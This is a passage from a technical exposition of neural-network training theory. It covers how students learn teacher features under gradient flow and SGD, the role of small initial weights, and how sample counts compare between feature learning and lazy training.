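In the limit, the loss falls in steps, dropping by λ_j²/S² of its initial value when the student learns feature j. If α = 1 and the teacher has very many features, the steps come at times T, 2T, 3T and so on. The first lowers the loss from 100 to 39 percent of its initial value, the second to 24 and the third to 17. After J steps, the remaining loss is roughly proportional to 1/J. Since J is proportional to the elapsed time t, the loss falls like 1/t.

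For general α above ½, the student has learned about t^(1/α) features by time t, where t is in units of log d. The squared strengths of the features after the Jth add up to about J^(1−2α). Corollary 1 combines these facts: the remaining loss lies between constant multiples of

t^(−(2α−1)/α) + m^(−(2α−1)).

The first term falls with training time, while the second is error that a student with m neurons cannot remove. For α = 1, the sum is 1/t + 1/m. Once 1/t is much smaller than 1/m, training ten times as long helps little unless the student is also wider.

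The formula describes the overall trend of the staircase, which still has distinct steps when d is infinite. In a network of realistic size, the steps blur together. With α = 1 they are evenly spaced, but the climb for feature j takes time proportional to j, so from about the third feature on, each climb overlaps with the next. Ben Arous and colleagues used online SGD to train a student on a teacher with 2,400 features in 3,200 dimensions, also with α = 1, and the loss followed a smooth power law. Some researchers explain the loss curves of large language models in the same way, as the sum of many steps.

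When α is below ½, the remaining loss is instead 1 − Ct^((1−2α)/α), where t is time in units of r log d and C is a constant, until it reaches zero or the limit set by the student's width. For α = ¼ this is 1 − Ct², so the loss falls slowly at first and then faster. If the student is narrower than the teacher, the limit is 1 − (m/r)^(1−2α). With α = ¼, a student with a quarter as many neurons as the teacher has features still removes half of the loss. As α approaches zero, the curve turns into a single drop, because features of equal strength all align at the same time.

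### Widths proportional to the dimension

Ben Arous and colleagues built on a solution that Martin and colleagues had found in 2023 for even wider networks, in which m and r are both fixed fractions of d. Their student does not subtract the average from its output, and this adds a term to gradient flow:

dW/dt = 2(A − WWᵀ)W + trace(A − WWᵀ)W.

The new term multiplies W by a number. It therefore leaves the span of the weights alone, and the alignments still obey the Riccati equation. What changes is the length of the weight vectors, and the effect depends on a single unknown function ψ(t), the integral of trace(WWᵀ) from time 0 to t. Martin and colleagues show that ψ satisfies

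ψ(t) = ¼ trace log[I + 4∫_0^t M(s)ᵀM(s)ds], with M(s) = exp(s·trace(A) − ψ(s)) exp(2sA)W_0.

The equation defines ψ only implicitly, because ψ appears on both sides. But the right-hand side depends only on values of ψ up to time t, so a computer can solve the equation forwards in time.

To take the limit of large d, they assume that the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular and of equal length, and that the student's initial weight vectors are too. The right-hand side then depends on the random start only through the angles between the teacher's and student's random subspaces. The distribution of these angles converges to a known one as d grows. In this limit, every run therefore follows the same curve, which depends on the dimension only through m/d and r/d. Simulations with ordinary Gaussian weights gave curves that had a similar shape but converged to a different limit.

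The overlap between the student's matrix and the teacher's starts at √(mr)/d and ends at the smaller of √(m/r) and 1. For a student of width m = d/4 and a teacher of width r = d/2, it rises from 0.35 to 0.71. If the widths are swapped, it starts at the same value and reaches 1. The student therefore recovers the whole target if it is at least as wide as the teacher.

Training takes time of order d in these units only because Martin and colleagues normalise the target so that each feature has strength 1/r. The time has no extra factor of log d because the starting alignment, m/d, is a fixed fraction.

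The following table puts the results on a common scale, where the strongest feature has strength 1 and the flow is dW/dt = (A − WWᵀ)W. It omits constant factors. The last row comes from *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, a study of finite data discussed later.

| Result | Widths | Starting alignment | Time in the original units | Time on the common scale |
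|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Arous and colleagues, α > ½ | m fixed, r grows | tends to 0 | log d | log d |
| Ben Arous and colleagues, α < ½ | m proportional to r, r grows like d^β | tends to 0 | r log d | r^α log d |
| Martin and colleagues | m and r proportional to d | fixed fraction | d | constant |
| *High-Dimensional Analysis* | m and r proportional to d | fixed fraction | constant | constant |

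The second row splits the factor r into r^α, which reflects the weakness of the last features, and r^(1−α), which comes from the normalisation of the two networks. When the features have equal strengths, the entire factor r comes from normalisation, and on the common scale the student aligns with all r features in a time of order log d. A larger learning rate could compensate for the normalisation, as long as the training steps stay small enough for gradient flow to describe them.

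### Surplus neurons slow down the final fit

Extra width raises the starting alignment a little and lets the student fit more features, but it also seems to slow the loss's final approach to zero. Martin and colleagues prove that if the student and teacher have the same width, below d, the loss falls at least as fast as exp(−4μt), where μ is the strength of the weakest feature. If the student is wider than the teacher and the teacher is narrower than the input, they prove only a bound of order 1/t². In simulations with m = d/2 and r = d/4, the loss multiplied by t² levelled off, which suggests that the true decay is no faster.

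The slow part comes from directions in which the teacher has no feature. A student with m = r neurons uses all of them to fit the features, so none of the initially positive eigenvalues of WWᵀ has to vanish. A wider student has m − r surplus directions whose eigenvalues must shrink to zero. As with one feature, each of these eigenvalues decays like 1/(2t), because the loss depends on the fourth power of the surplus weights and is therefore very flat near zero. Together, the surplus directions contribute (m − r)/(16t²) to the loss.

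This slowdown matters mainly when one wants a very precise fit. On the common scale, a loss that falls like exp(−2t) reaches one millionth at about t = 7. With a single surplus neuron, it gets there at about t = 250. Reducing the loss by another factor of 100 takes 2.3 more time units without the surplus neuron and 2,250 more with it. The alignments are unaffected. Small initial weights help, because the surplus part of WWᵀ never exceeds its starting size. If the teacher has at least d independent features, there are no surplus directions, so even a very wide student converges exponentially.

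### The same slowdown with ReLU neurons

The slowdown seen with squared activations also occurs with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common activation that passes positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (Xu and Du, 2023) proves this for Gaussian inputs. The teacher is a single neuron with weight vector v, and the student sums the outputs of its neurons, which start from small random weights.

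Earlier work had shown that a student with one neuron converges exponentially. Xu and Du show that with two or more neurons the loss falls like 1/t³. They prove that gradient descent is at least this fast and that gradient flow is no faster, so the slowdown in this case is not just the result of a loose upper bound. In their experiments, the slowdown appeared as soon as the student had a second neuron.

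The cause is again a kind of error that barely affects the loss. The weights of two student neurons can add up to v while leaning away from it in opposite directions by a small amount z. For most inputs, both neurons are active or both are silent, and their sum is exactly right. Errors occur only for inputs near the boundary where the teacher switches on, because one student neuron may be active there while the other is silent. The share of such inputs is proportional to z, and the squared error on them is proportional to z². The loss is therefore of order z³ and the force on z is of order z², so z decays like 1/t. If the student has only one neuron, no second neuron can cancel its error, so the loss is of order z² and falls exponentially.

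Xu and Du add up the distances between the perpendicular parts of all pairs of student neurons and prove that the sum shrinks no faster than 1/t. This limit doesn't apply to some special starting weights. For example, if all student neurons start with identical weights, they move together and behave like one neuron. Random initialization avoids such cases with high probability.

Zhu, Liu and Cevher (2025), in *How Gradient Descent Balances Features*, extend the convergence proof to several teacher neurons, which must be perpendicular and equally long. In the first of three phases, each student neuron turns towards one teacher neuron. The student neurons then grow until the lengths in each group add up to their teacher's length, and finally the loss falls at least as fast as 1/t³. Student neurons in the same group end up with similar lengths, so they contribute about equally to reproducing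 their teacher neuron. Zhu and colleagues do not prove a matching lower limit on the loss, so they extend the guarantee of convergence but not the proof of the slowdown. In their experiments, with 100 input coordinates, extra student neurons shortened the alignment phase but barely changed the final rate.

Their theorem also covers little of how alignment begins, because it assumes that every student neuron already has a substantial overlap with exactly one teacher neuron and is nearly perpendicular to the others. Random weights in high dimension do not satisfy this, because they are nearly perpendicular to all the teacher neurons. The theorem therefore leaves out the search for the features, the part of training that takes time of order log d with squared activations.

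### Finite data and regularisation

All these results use the population loss. *High-Dimensional Analysis* instead uses a fixed training set of n examples, again with squared activations, and takes n proportional to d² and both widths proportional to d. A teacher this wide has on the order of d² free parameters, so a much smaller training set could not determine it. Training also includes regularisation, a penalty γ‖W‖² that discourages large weights.

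Finite data change the equation for the weights in two ways. A random matrix N(t) is added to the teacher's matrix A, because the student sees only a sample of the data. There is also a memory term, because the student uses the same examples again and again, and its earlier weights continue to influence how well it fits them. With Z = WWᵀ, the equation is

dW/dt = 2[∫_0^t R(t, s)(A + N(s) − Z(s))ds]W − 2γW,

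where R(t, s) measures how strongly the state at time s still matters at time t. If n grows much faster than d², the noise and the memory disappear, and the equation becomes an Oja flow again. Otherwise W remains a large matrix that interacts with its own past, so the reduction to a few equations fails. The derivation uses methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous.

The long-term behaviour is simpler if one assumes that the memory fades and the noise settles down. The weights then follow an Oja flow whose target is A + √ξN, with N now a fixed random matrix. The noise level satisfies

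ξ = (d²/2n)(E + Δ/2),

where E is the student's final squared error, averaged over the d directions, and Δ is the variance of any noise in the training outputs. Since E depends on ξ in turn, one has to solve for both together. The student's final matrix follows from a simple recipe: take A + √ξN, subtract a number q from every eigenvalue, and keep the m largest eigenvalues that are still positive. The regularisation strength determines q. In simulations with d = 100, this recipe reproduced the training loss, the error and the distribution of eigenvalues.

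The recipe explains why adding width eventually stops helping. Once m exceeds the number of eigenvalues that remain positive, additional neurons have nothing to fit, and the final result no longer depends on m. This threshold is below d, and stronger regularisation lowers it by pushing more eigenvalues below zero.

With unlimited data, regularisation also removes the slow 1/t² tail that surplus neurons add to the loss. It subtracts γ from every eigenvalue of the target, so a surplus direction has eigenvalue −γ instead of zero, and its weights decay exponentially. However, the learned feature strengths are all too small by γ, and the student does not learn features weaker than γ at all.

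With finite data, the noise spreads the eigenvalues out, and some of them lie very close to zero. By time t, the flow has converged for all eigenvalues except those within about 1/t of zero. These make up a fraction of order 1/t, and each contributes a squared error of order 1/t², so the squared distance to the final matrix falls like 1/t³. A student below the threshold width can keep only the eigenvalues above a cutoff, and the flow is slow to separate those just above it from those just below, because they are all clearly positive and almost equal. At time t, a fraction of order 1/t is still not separated, and each of these eigenvalues causes an error of fixed size, so the squared distance falls only like 1/t, more slowly than for a wider student. For any finite d, the decay eventually becomes exponential, but only after a time of order d.

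Extra width can also require more data. Suppose the outputs contain no noise, the regularisation is vanishingly weak and the teacher's width is 0.3d. According to the formulas in *High-Dimensional Analysis*, a student of the same width recovers the teacher exactly from about 0.26d² examples. A wider student needs more, up to about 0.33d² at a width of 0.54d, and the requirement stays constant beyond that width. When the outputs are noisy, more data can increase the student's error, which peaks near the largest data set the student can fit exactly and then falls.

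Without regularisation, the recipe fails for small data sets, because many weight matrices fit the examples perfectly and the initial weights influence which one training reaches. In simulations, changing only the variance of the initial weights substantially changed the final error. The effect disappeared once the data set was too large for the student to fit noisy outputs exactly.

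## Small initial weights: directions are learned before the loss falls

The size of the initial weights also determines when the loss begins to fall. If the weights start very small, the network's output is close to zero, and the loss barely changes until the weights grow. They grow exponentially, so this takes time proportional to log(1/ρ), where ρ measures their initial size.

The S-shaped curve of Saxe and colleagues already contains this logarithm, which is separate from log d, but their weights point in the right directions from the start. In an October 2026 paper, Martin and colleagues solve a two-layer linear network whose weights start small and unaligned. They prove that the weights first turn towards the features while the loss stays at its initial value, and only then grow.

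### The network and its assumptions

The network computes UVᵀx, and the inputs are whitened, so the loss is again ½‖UVᵀ − C‖² plus a constant. The number of hidden neurons m is a fixed fraction, less than one, of the input dimension d. The numbers of outputs and features also grow in proportion to d. The features' strengths all lie between two positive bounds that do not depend on d.

The output weights U start at zero. The hidden weights V start at √(2ρ)R, where the columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span a random subspace, so each column of V has squared length 2ρ. These starting weights are unusual, but they make UᵀU − VᵀV a multiple of the identity, as the exact solution requires. Martin and colleagues combine that solution with random matrix theory, letting d go to infinity and then ρ go to zero.

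### Why directions change before sizes

While the weights are small, the product UVᵀ is negligible compared with C, and gradient flow reduces to

dU/dt = CV, dV/dt = CᵀU.

These equations are linear, and each feature evolves separately. For a feature of strength λ, the component of the hidden weights along its input direction grows by the factor cosh(λt). The component of the output weights along the matching output direction equals the initial hidden-weight component multiplied by sinh(λt). Both factors soon approach exp(λt)/2, so the feature's contribution to UVᵀ grows like exp(2λt).

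These factors differ from feature to feature but do not depend on ρ. They change the proportions between the components of the weights, and therefore the weights' directions, within a time of order 1/λ, however small the weights are. But the contribution to the output is only of order ρ exp(2λt), so the loss hardly moves until t approaches log(1/ρ)/(2λ). Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) named this effect silent alignment in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*.

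If the target has only a few features and d is large, the exact solution gives simple formulas. The ratio a/(1 − a) grows by the factor cosh²(λt), and the network's output contains the feature at half its final strength at about the time

(1/2λ)[log(1/ρ) + log(1/a_0) + log(2λ)],

where a_0 is the starting alignment. Both logarithms appear side by side. With a fixed number of neurons, log(1/a_0) is the familiar log(d/m). In the setting of Martin and colleagues, m/d is a fixed fraction, so this term stays constant as d grows. The directions therefore align in a time of order one, and only log(1/ρ) can make the wait long.

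### An example with three features

Suppose the features have strengths 2, 1 and 0.5, and ρ = 10⁻⁸. Since log(10⁸) is 18.4, the expression log(1/ρ)/(2λ) predicts that they appear in the output near t = 4.6, 9.2 and 18.4. The squared error ‖UVᵀ − C‖² starts at 2² + 1² + 0.5² = 5.25. It drops to 1.25 when the network has learned the first feature, to 0.25 after the second and to 0 after the third. For a network with m = d/2 and large d, the formulas give these values:

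| Time | Alignment, strength 2 | Alignment, strength 1 | Alignment, strength 0.5 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.25 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 5.16 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At t = 2, the weights have almost finished turning towards the strongest feature, but the squared error has fallen by only 0.00003, so someone watching only the loss would think training had not started.

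The features reach half strength at t = 5.1, 9.9 and 19.1, a little later than predicted, because the simple expression leaves out the formula's two smaller terms. Each feature takes 2.2/λ time units to grow from 10 to 90 percent of its final strength, regardless of ρ. Smaller initial weights therefore lengthen the plateaus but not the drops. With ρ = 10⁻⁴⁰, the predicted times become 23, 46 and 92.

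The alignment is completely silent only if the weakest feature aligns before the strongest one appears in the output. For networks with several outputs, Atanasov and colleagues require 1/λ_min to be much smaller than (1/λ_max) log(λ_max/ρ), apart from constant factors. The example satisfies this only roughly, since the weakest feature is still turning when the loss first starts to drop. A feature of strength 0.05 would have barely begun to align by then, but it would be fully aligned long before it appeared in the output at t = 184.

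### From saddle to saddle

The loss plateaus near saddles, which are points where the gradient is zero but some small changes to the weights lower the loss. One saddle is the point where all weights are zero. Small initial weights lie close to it, where the gradient is weak, so training takes a long time to move away. After the first drop in the loss, the network reproduces only the strongest feature. This is another saddle, so the loss plateaus again.

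Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*. They prove that training from vanishingly small weights goes from the saddle at zero to another saddle, where every weight matrix has rank one. For networks with more than three layers, they guarantee this only with a probability of at least one half. They conjecture that training then continues from saddle to saddle, with the rank rising each time.

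For two layers, Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019) had already proved the whole sequence in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, but only for weights that start in the target's singular directions. They measured time in units of the logarithm of the initial size and showed that each feature is learned abruptly, at a time proportional to 1/λ. Martin and colleagues obtain the same steps from random directions. They treat the steps as known and focus on what happens when the number of features grows with d.

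### From steps to a moving front

With many closely spaced strengths, the steps merge. At time t, the network has learned only the features stronger than log(1/ρ)/(2t). This threshold falls over time, and the remaining squared error is the sum of the squares of the strengths below it. Errors in direction contribute nothing in the limit, because the weights have already aligned with the features. Martin and colleagues compare the falling threshold to a wave that Lampinen and Ganguli had found for weights aligned from the start.

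For example, let the feature strengths lie evenly between 0.35 and 2, with ρ = 10⁻⁸ and enough neurons to learn every feature. The front starts at strength 2 at t = 4.6, passes strength 1 at t = 9.2 and reaches the weakest feature at t = 26. When it passes strength 1, the network has learned 61 percent of the features, which account for 88 percent of the initial squared error. If the network has fewer neurons than the target has features, the front stops once the network has learned m features.

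Separate steps remain visible only if the wait between neighbouring features lasts longer than a drop in the loss. With 450 features in the same range, ρ would have to be roughly 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, so the front is the more realistic picture for large networks. Martin and colleagues saw steps in simulations with only 24 and 96 inputs, and these became sharper as ρ decreased.

### How fast the directions converge

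Martin and colleagues also calculate how quickly the subspace of input directions the network uses approaches the correct one. They measure the distance by taking the squared distance between the projections onto the two subspaces, which is twice the total missing alignment, and dividing it by d. If the network is overparameterised, this measure falls like exp(−2λ_min t), apart from a power of t, where λ_min is the strength of the weakest feature. If the network is underparameterised, with fewer neurons than features, it falls only like 1/t.

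As in narrow quadratic students, the decay is 1/t because the network must separate the features just above a cutoff from those just below it. An overparameterised network only has to separate the features from directions that don't affect the output, and even the weakest feature differs from those directions by λ_min.

The effect is large when strengths are spread evenly between 0.35 and 2. When m = 0.55d and there are 0.9d features, the distance at t = 10 is still about 8 percent of its initial value. It is about 0.06 percent when m = 0.75d and there are 0.55d features.

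Martin and colleagues prove that a gap in the strengths restores exponential convergence for the subspace of the k strongest features. If feature k is stronger than feature k + 1 by an amount g that does not shrink as d grows, the squared distance is at most of order exp(−2gt). Without a gap, their bound is of order 1/t. In the three-feature example, g is 1 between the first two features and 0.5 between the last two, so the network separates the first two faster.

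An overparameterised network has nothing to align on the output side. U starts at zero and first moves in proportion to CV, so its columns span the target's output directions from the first instant. Starting U at zero also prevents surplus neurons from slowing the final fit, as they would in a quadratic student. The surplus directions of V keep their squared size of 2ρ, but U has no matching components, so they never affect the output.

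To check the theorems, Martin and colleagues ran gradient descent with 500 inputs and a step size of 0.001, averaging over 10 random starts. In one comparison, the network had 375 neurons and the target had 275 features. The alignment curves for different values of ρ matched the predicted curve when plotted against t, and the loss curves approached their prediction when plotted against t/log(1/ρ). Another set of simulations, with 275 neurons, went down to ρ = 10⁻⁴⁰ and followed the front as it moved through the strengths. The finite step size shifted the predicted times by at most about 0.1 percent. These tests confirm the calculations, but they do not show how far the theory extends to other data or networks, because the simulated networks satisfy all of its assumptions.

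### Earlier versions of the idea

Atanasov and colleagues had found the two phases for a linear network with a single output, where the target has just one feature. In their informal derivation, both layers start from small random weights. The directions align in a time of order 1/λ, whatever the initial size of the weights, and the loss falls at a time of order (1/λ) log(λ/ρ).

The alignment is visible in the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the output for another. During the silent phase, before the loss falls, the kernel becomes more sensitive to the feature than to other directions. After that, if the inputs are whitened, only its overall size grows. The trained network therefore computes almost the same function as kernel regression with the final kernel. Kernel regression is a classical method that is linear in its parameters. Lazy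 training also leads to kernel regression, but with the kernel of the random initial weights, whereas here the data shape the kernel first.

Stöger and Soltanolkotabi (2021), in *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning*, proved a related result for a finite number of measurements. They reconstruct a d × d matrix of low rank r from linear measurements by training a d × m matrix W, whose random initial entries they multiply by a small number α. As long as W is small, each step of gradient descent multiplies it by nearly the same fixed matrix, as in the power method. For m between 2r and d, their bound on the number of steps is a sum of three terms, each divided by ηλ_min:

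- log(2(λ_max/λ_min)√(d/m)) for the alignment,
- log(√λ_min/α) for the growth of the weights,
- a further term containing log(1/α) for the final fit.

The dimension appears in the alignment term as d/m, so that term does not depend on d when m is proportional to d. The initial size appears only in the other two terms. This is an upper bound, but Stöger and Soltanolkotabi saw the same pattern in experiments with d = 200, rank 5 and 10,000 measurements, where adding columns to W shortened the alignment phase and hardly affected the later ones.

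Their theorem also explains why smaller initial weights can justify longer training. As α shrinks, the error of the reconstructed matrix falls at least as fast as α^(21/16), while the training time grows only with log(1/α). When they started from large weights, with α = 0.5, the training error went to zero but the reconstruction hardly improved, which is typical of lazy training.

The logarithm applies only to two-layer networks. In linear networks with L > 2 layers, Jacot and colleagues find that the time to escape the first saddle is of order α^(−(L−2)). With initial weights of scale α = 10⁻⁴ (ρ = 10⁻⁸), three layers need a time of order 10,000, whereas log(1/α), the order for two layers, is about 9. According to Atanasov and colleagues, alignment slows by the same power in these deeper networks. The two phases therefore no longer have separate time scales, although alignment still came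 first in their simulations.

### Training time as a limit on rank

Because stronger features appear first, the training time limits the rank of the matrix UVᵀ that the network computes. At time t, this rank is effectively the number of features stronger than log(1/ρ)/(2t), and it cannot exceed the network's width. Stopping the three-feature example at t = 14 gives nearly the best rank-two approximation of the target.

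Gidel and colleagues point out that a linear model with only one layer, by contrast, learns all components at the same time. With whitened inputs and zero initial weights, its matrix at time t is (1 − exp(−t))C, so early stopping gives a scaled-down copy of the whole target instead of its strongest part.

A limit on rank can improve predictions on new data if the strong features reflect real structure and the weak ones are mostly sampling noise. The theorems of Martin and colleagues do not establish this, because they describe how the network fits C, whatever mixture of signal and noise C contains. Jacot and colleagues tested a favourable case by training deep linear networks to complete a 30 × 30 matrix of rank one from 20 percent of its entries. The error on the missing entries approached zero when the initial weights were small, whereas networks with large initial weights found matrices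 of nearly full rank that did no better than guessing zero for every entry.

### Without whitened inputs

The early phase depends less on whitening than the later one. The linear equations for small weights contain C but not the input covariance matrix Σ, which appears only in terms of higher order in the weights. Martin and colleagues therefore expect early alignment even without whitening, although their exact solution requires it.

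However, the weights then align with the singular directions of C, which may differ from the features. For a single output β·x, Atanasov and colleagues show that the hidden weights first turn towards Σβ. Suppose that two uncorrelated inputs have variances 4 and 1 and influence the output equally, so β points along (1, 1). The weights first turn towards (4, 1), which is 31 degrees from the feature and has an alignment of only 0.74 with it. They turn the rest of the way while the loss is falling.

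Gidel and colleagues treat a more favourable case, in which Σ and C share their directions, at least approximately. The features still appear one after another at times proportional to 1/λ, but λ is now the product of an input direction's variance and its influence on the output. The network may therefore learn a weak influence along a high-variance direction before a strong one along a low-variance direction. If Σ and C do not share their directions, the spectrum of C no longer determines the order in advance, and Martin and colleagues note that the order may then depend on the course of training. They leave open whether the two phases persist when the width grows with d.

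## From continuous time to training steps: the learning rate and the data

Gradient flow is an idealisation of training, which in practice takes a finite number of steps, each using computation and often fresh data. In gradient flow, the learning rate η only sets the unit of time, so doubling it halves the number of steps and leaves the path of the weights unchanged.

Real algorithms leave this path because a long step can overshoot where the loss is strongly curved, and because a gradient computed from a few examples is noisy. Curvature limits the learning rate η to a value that does not depend on the input dimension d, but noise can force η down to about 1/d, so a flow time of order log d can require millions of training steps.

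### Full gradients keep the logarithm

Suppose that each step uses the exact gradient of the population loss. While the weights are small, gradient descent then works like the power method, and a single neuron's alignment with a feature of strength λ reaches one half after about

(log d)/(2 log(1 + ηλ))

steps, which is close to (log d)/(2ηλ) when ηλ is small. With ηλ = 0.1, this is 36 steps for a thousand input coordinates and 72 for a million.

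The curvature near the solution sets the upper limit on the learning rate η. If the loss has second derivative S along some direction, a step multiplies the remaining error in that direction by 1 − ηS, so the error grows if η exceeds 2/S. At the minimum of the one-feature problem, the largest second derivative is 2λ, so η must stay below 1/λ. With several features, the strongest one sets this limit, and feature j needs on the order of (λ_1/λ_j) log d steps.

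The number of steps stays logarithmic with a finite data set, as long as every step uses all the data. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2018) proved this for phase retrieval, the one-feature quadratic problem, in *Gradient Descent with Random Initialization*. If the number of samples is d times a power of log d and the learning rate is constant, gradient descent from random weights reaches a relative error of ε in about log d + log(1/ε) steps.

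The proof is difficult because the algorithm reuses its data, so after the first step the weights depend on the same samples that determine the next gradient. Chen and colleagues compare the run with imaginary runs that each leave out one sample. The runs stay so close together that the weights behave almost as if every step used new data. In their experiments, with up to 1,000 coordinates, ten samples per coordinate and η = 0.1, the error stayed nearly flat for a few tens of steps and then fell to five-digit accuracy within about 200 steps.

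### Why single examples force small steps

Online SGD computes each gradient from a single new example. We can see how this affects the learning rate with one neuron, whose weight vector w the algorithm rescales to length one after every step. The neuron's overlap with the feature θ is h = θ·w, so the alignment is h², and |h| starts at about d^(−1/2).

The gradient from one example x is a multiple of x, with a coefficient of order one. Since x has d coordinates with variance one, the gradient's squared length is of order d. The average gradient over examples is much smaller, and early in training it is a pull of size λh towards the feature. The noise in the gradient can overwhelm this pull in two ways.

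First, it dilutes the overlap. Most of the noise is perpendicular to both w and θ, so a step increases the squared length of w from 1 to about 1 + η²d. Rescaling w to length one then shrinks h by a fraction of about η²d/2. In the same step, the pull increases h by a fraction ηλ. The pull wins only if

η < 2λ/d.

Second, the noise has a small component along θ itself, which shifts h by a random amount of order η at each step. These shifts form a random walk, and after k steps their sum is of order η√k. Alignment takes about (log d)/(ηλ) steps, apart from a constant factor. Requiring the random walk to stay below the starting overlap d^(−1/2) over that many steps gives

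η < λ/(d log d).

Both conditions therefore require η to be at most about 1/d. The second is slightly too strict, because random shifts matter mainly during the first 1/(ηλ) steps, before h has grown. Counting only those steps removes the logarithm.

With the stricter choice of η, the number of steps is (log d)/(ηλ) = (d log² d)/λ². For d = 10,000, with λ and all other constants set to 1, the flow time log d is about 9. The learning rate is 1/(d log d), or about 0.00001, so training takes roughly 850,000 steps and the same number of samples. The dependence on λ is also steeper than in gradient flow. A feature half as strong requires twice the flow time and half the learning rate, and therefore four times as many samples.

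*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) makes this kind of argument rigorous for a broad class of targets with one hidden direction. For quadratic targets, it proves that online SGD succeeds with many more than d log² d samples and that the overlap stays near zero with far fewer than d log d. These bounds differ by a factor of log d, as do the two ways of counting the random shifts.

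They also show that once the overlap has reached some fixed size, online SGD needs only about d more samples to come close to full alignment. When d is very large, reaching that fixed size therefore uses almost all the data. At realistic sizes, the final phase still uses a noticeable share because log d grows so slowly. In simulations with 3,000 coordinates and 300,000 samples, runs from random starts left the plateau at different times, while runs that started with an overlap of 0.5 stayed close to the population curve. For a single neuron, the reduced equations are thus least reliable during the initial search, which is also the longest phase.

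### Batches save steps but not samples

An algorithm can also average the gradient over a batch of B new examples. This divides the squared length of the noise by B and allows a learning rate B times as large, so the number of steps falls by a factor of B while the number of samples stays the same. Increasing B stops reducing the number of steps when B is about d, up to logarithmic factors, because η then reaches the limit set by the curvature. Ben Arous and colleagues used batches of d examples in their simulation with 2,400 features in 3,200 dimensions.

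The two methods also need similar amounts of arithmetic. Processing one example takes about d operations. Online SGD processes about d examples once each, and full-batch gradient descent processes a similar number about log d times each. Both therefore take about d² operations, up to logarithmic factors, even though online SGD takes far more steps.

### Learning rates of exactly order 1/d

In the limit of large d, the noise vanishes from the reduced equations if η shrinks faster than 1/d, but remains if η = c/d with a fixed constant c. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022) showed in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* that, for a general class of problems, the reduced equations match gradient flow below a critical scaling of the learning rate and gain a correction term at that scaling.

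*Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (Rangriz, 2025) calculates this term for a single neuron whose weight vector can change length. The noise keeps lengthening the vector, mostly in directions unrelated to the feature. For phase retrieval with noiseless outputs, a stable length exists only if c is below about 0.09. Above that value, the weights grow without bound.

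The equations of Rangriz also imply that the learning rate that gives the fastest alignment lies below this threshold. As c rises, the irrelevant part of the weight vector grows, which weakens the pull towards the feature. The overlap grows fastest per sample at c ≈ 0.076, and about a third more slowly at the threshold. If the fastest growth rate held for the entire climb, alignment would take about 1.2d log d samples, or 110,000 for d = 10,000. The earlier figure of 850,000 is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

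Noise in the outputs can make training fail in another way. If the noise variance is more than twice the variance of the clean outputs, then for a narrow range of c just below the threshold, the weights keep a stable length but the average update moves the overlap back towards zero. With a noise variance of 10 and a clean output variance of 2, this happens for c between 0.0455 and 0.0475.

### The theorem for many features

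Theorem 2 of Ben Arous and colleagues is the online SGD counterpart of their gradient flow result for many features. It makes the same assumptions about the feature strengths, λ_j = j^−α, and the widths of the two networks.

After each gradient step, the algorithm replaces W with W(WᵀW)^(−1/2), which makes the student's weight vectors perpendicular and of length one again without changing their span. In the continuous-time limit, this constraint does not affect alignment, because the weight vectors have the same span at all times with or without it. Because weight vectors of fixed length cannot represent the strengths of the features, a separate final step multiplies W by an m × m matrix fitted by least squares to new samples.

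Apart from powers of log d, the theorem gives the following learning rates and sample counts.

| Decay of the strengths | Learning rate | Steps and samples |
|---|---|---|
| α > ½ | 1/d | d |
| α < ½ | 1/(d r^α) | d r^(1+α) |

As d grows, the loss with this many samples gets arbitrarily close to the lowest value that the student's width permits. Each alignment again switches from nearly 0 to nearly 1, at the step k for which ηk equals the switching time in gradient flow.

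The lower row follows from the one-feature argument. The weakest features have strength r^−α, and the learning rate must be of order λ/d, where λ is the strength of the weakest feature the student has to learn. Dividing the flow time, r log d, by this learning rate gives d r^(1+α) up to logarithms. Ben Arous and colleagues conjecture that about dr samples would suffice, since r directions in d dimensions have about dr free parameters. The theorem already achieves this when all features have equal strength (α = 0).

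The comparison argument used for gradient flow fails for plain discrete steps. These steps drop terms of order η², so a matrix that starts larger may not stay larger, even without noise. Ben Arous and colleagues construct a slightly different step that preserves the ordering, then bound the real iteration between two sequences of such steps, one with a slightly larger learning rate and the other with a slightly smaller one. They also bound the noise matrix by its largest effect on any single direction. Earlier proofs summed its effects over all directions, which makes the bound worse as r grows.

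The logarithmic factors matter at realistic sizes. The theorem does not specify their power in the sample count, and it allows m² log⁵ d samples for the final fit. For ten neurons and d = 10,000, that is 6.6 million samples, more than the 850,000 estimated above for learning a feature. The fit has only 55 unknowns, so the bound is probably loose, but the final fit is certain to need comparatively few samples only when d is much larger.

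The theorem does not cover ordinary SGD, which lets the lengths of the weight vectors change during training. Ben Arous and colleagues conjecture that ordinary SGD follows the same scaling laws, and their simulation with 3,200 dimensions supports the conjecture.

### How much lazy training would need

Lazy training needs about d² samples because a quadratic function of d inputs has about d²/2 coefficients, and a lazy network cannot use the fact that the target depends on only a few directions. The following table compares d² with the estimate d log² d for a few dominant features, again with all constants set to 1.

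| Input coordinates d | Flow time | Samples, feature learning | Samples, lazy training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 48,000 | 1,000,000 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 850,000 | 100,000,000 | 118 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 190,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 5,200 |

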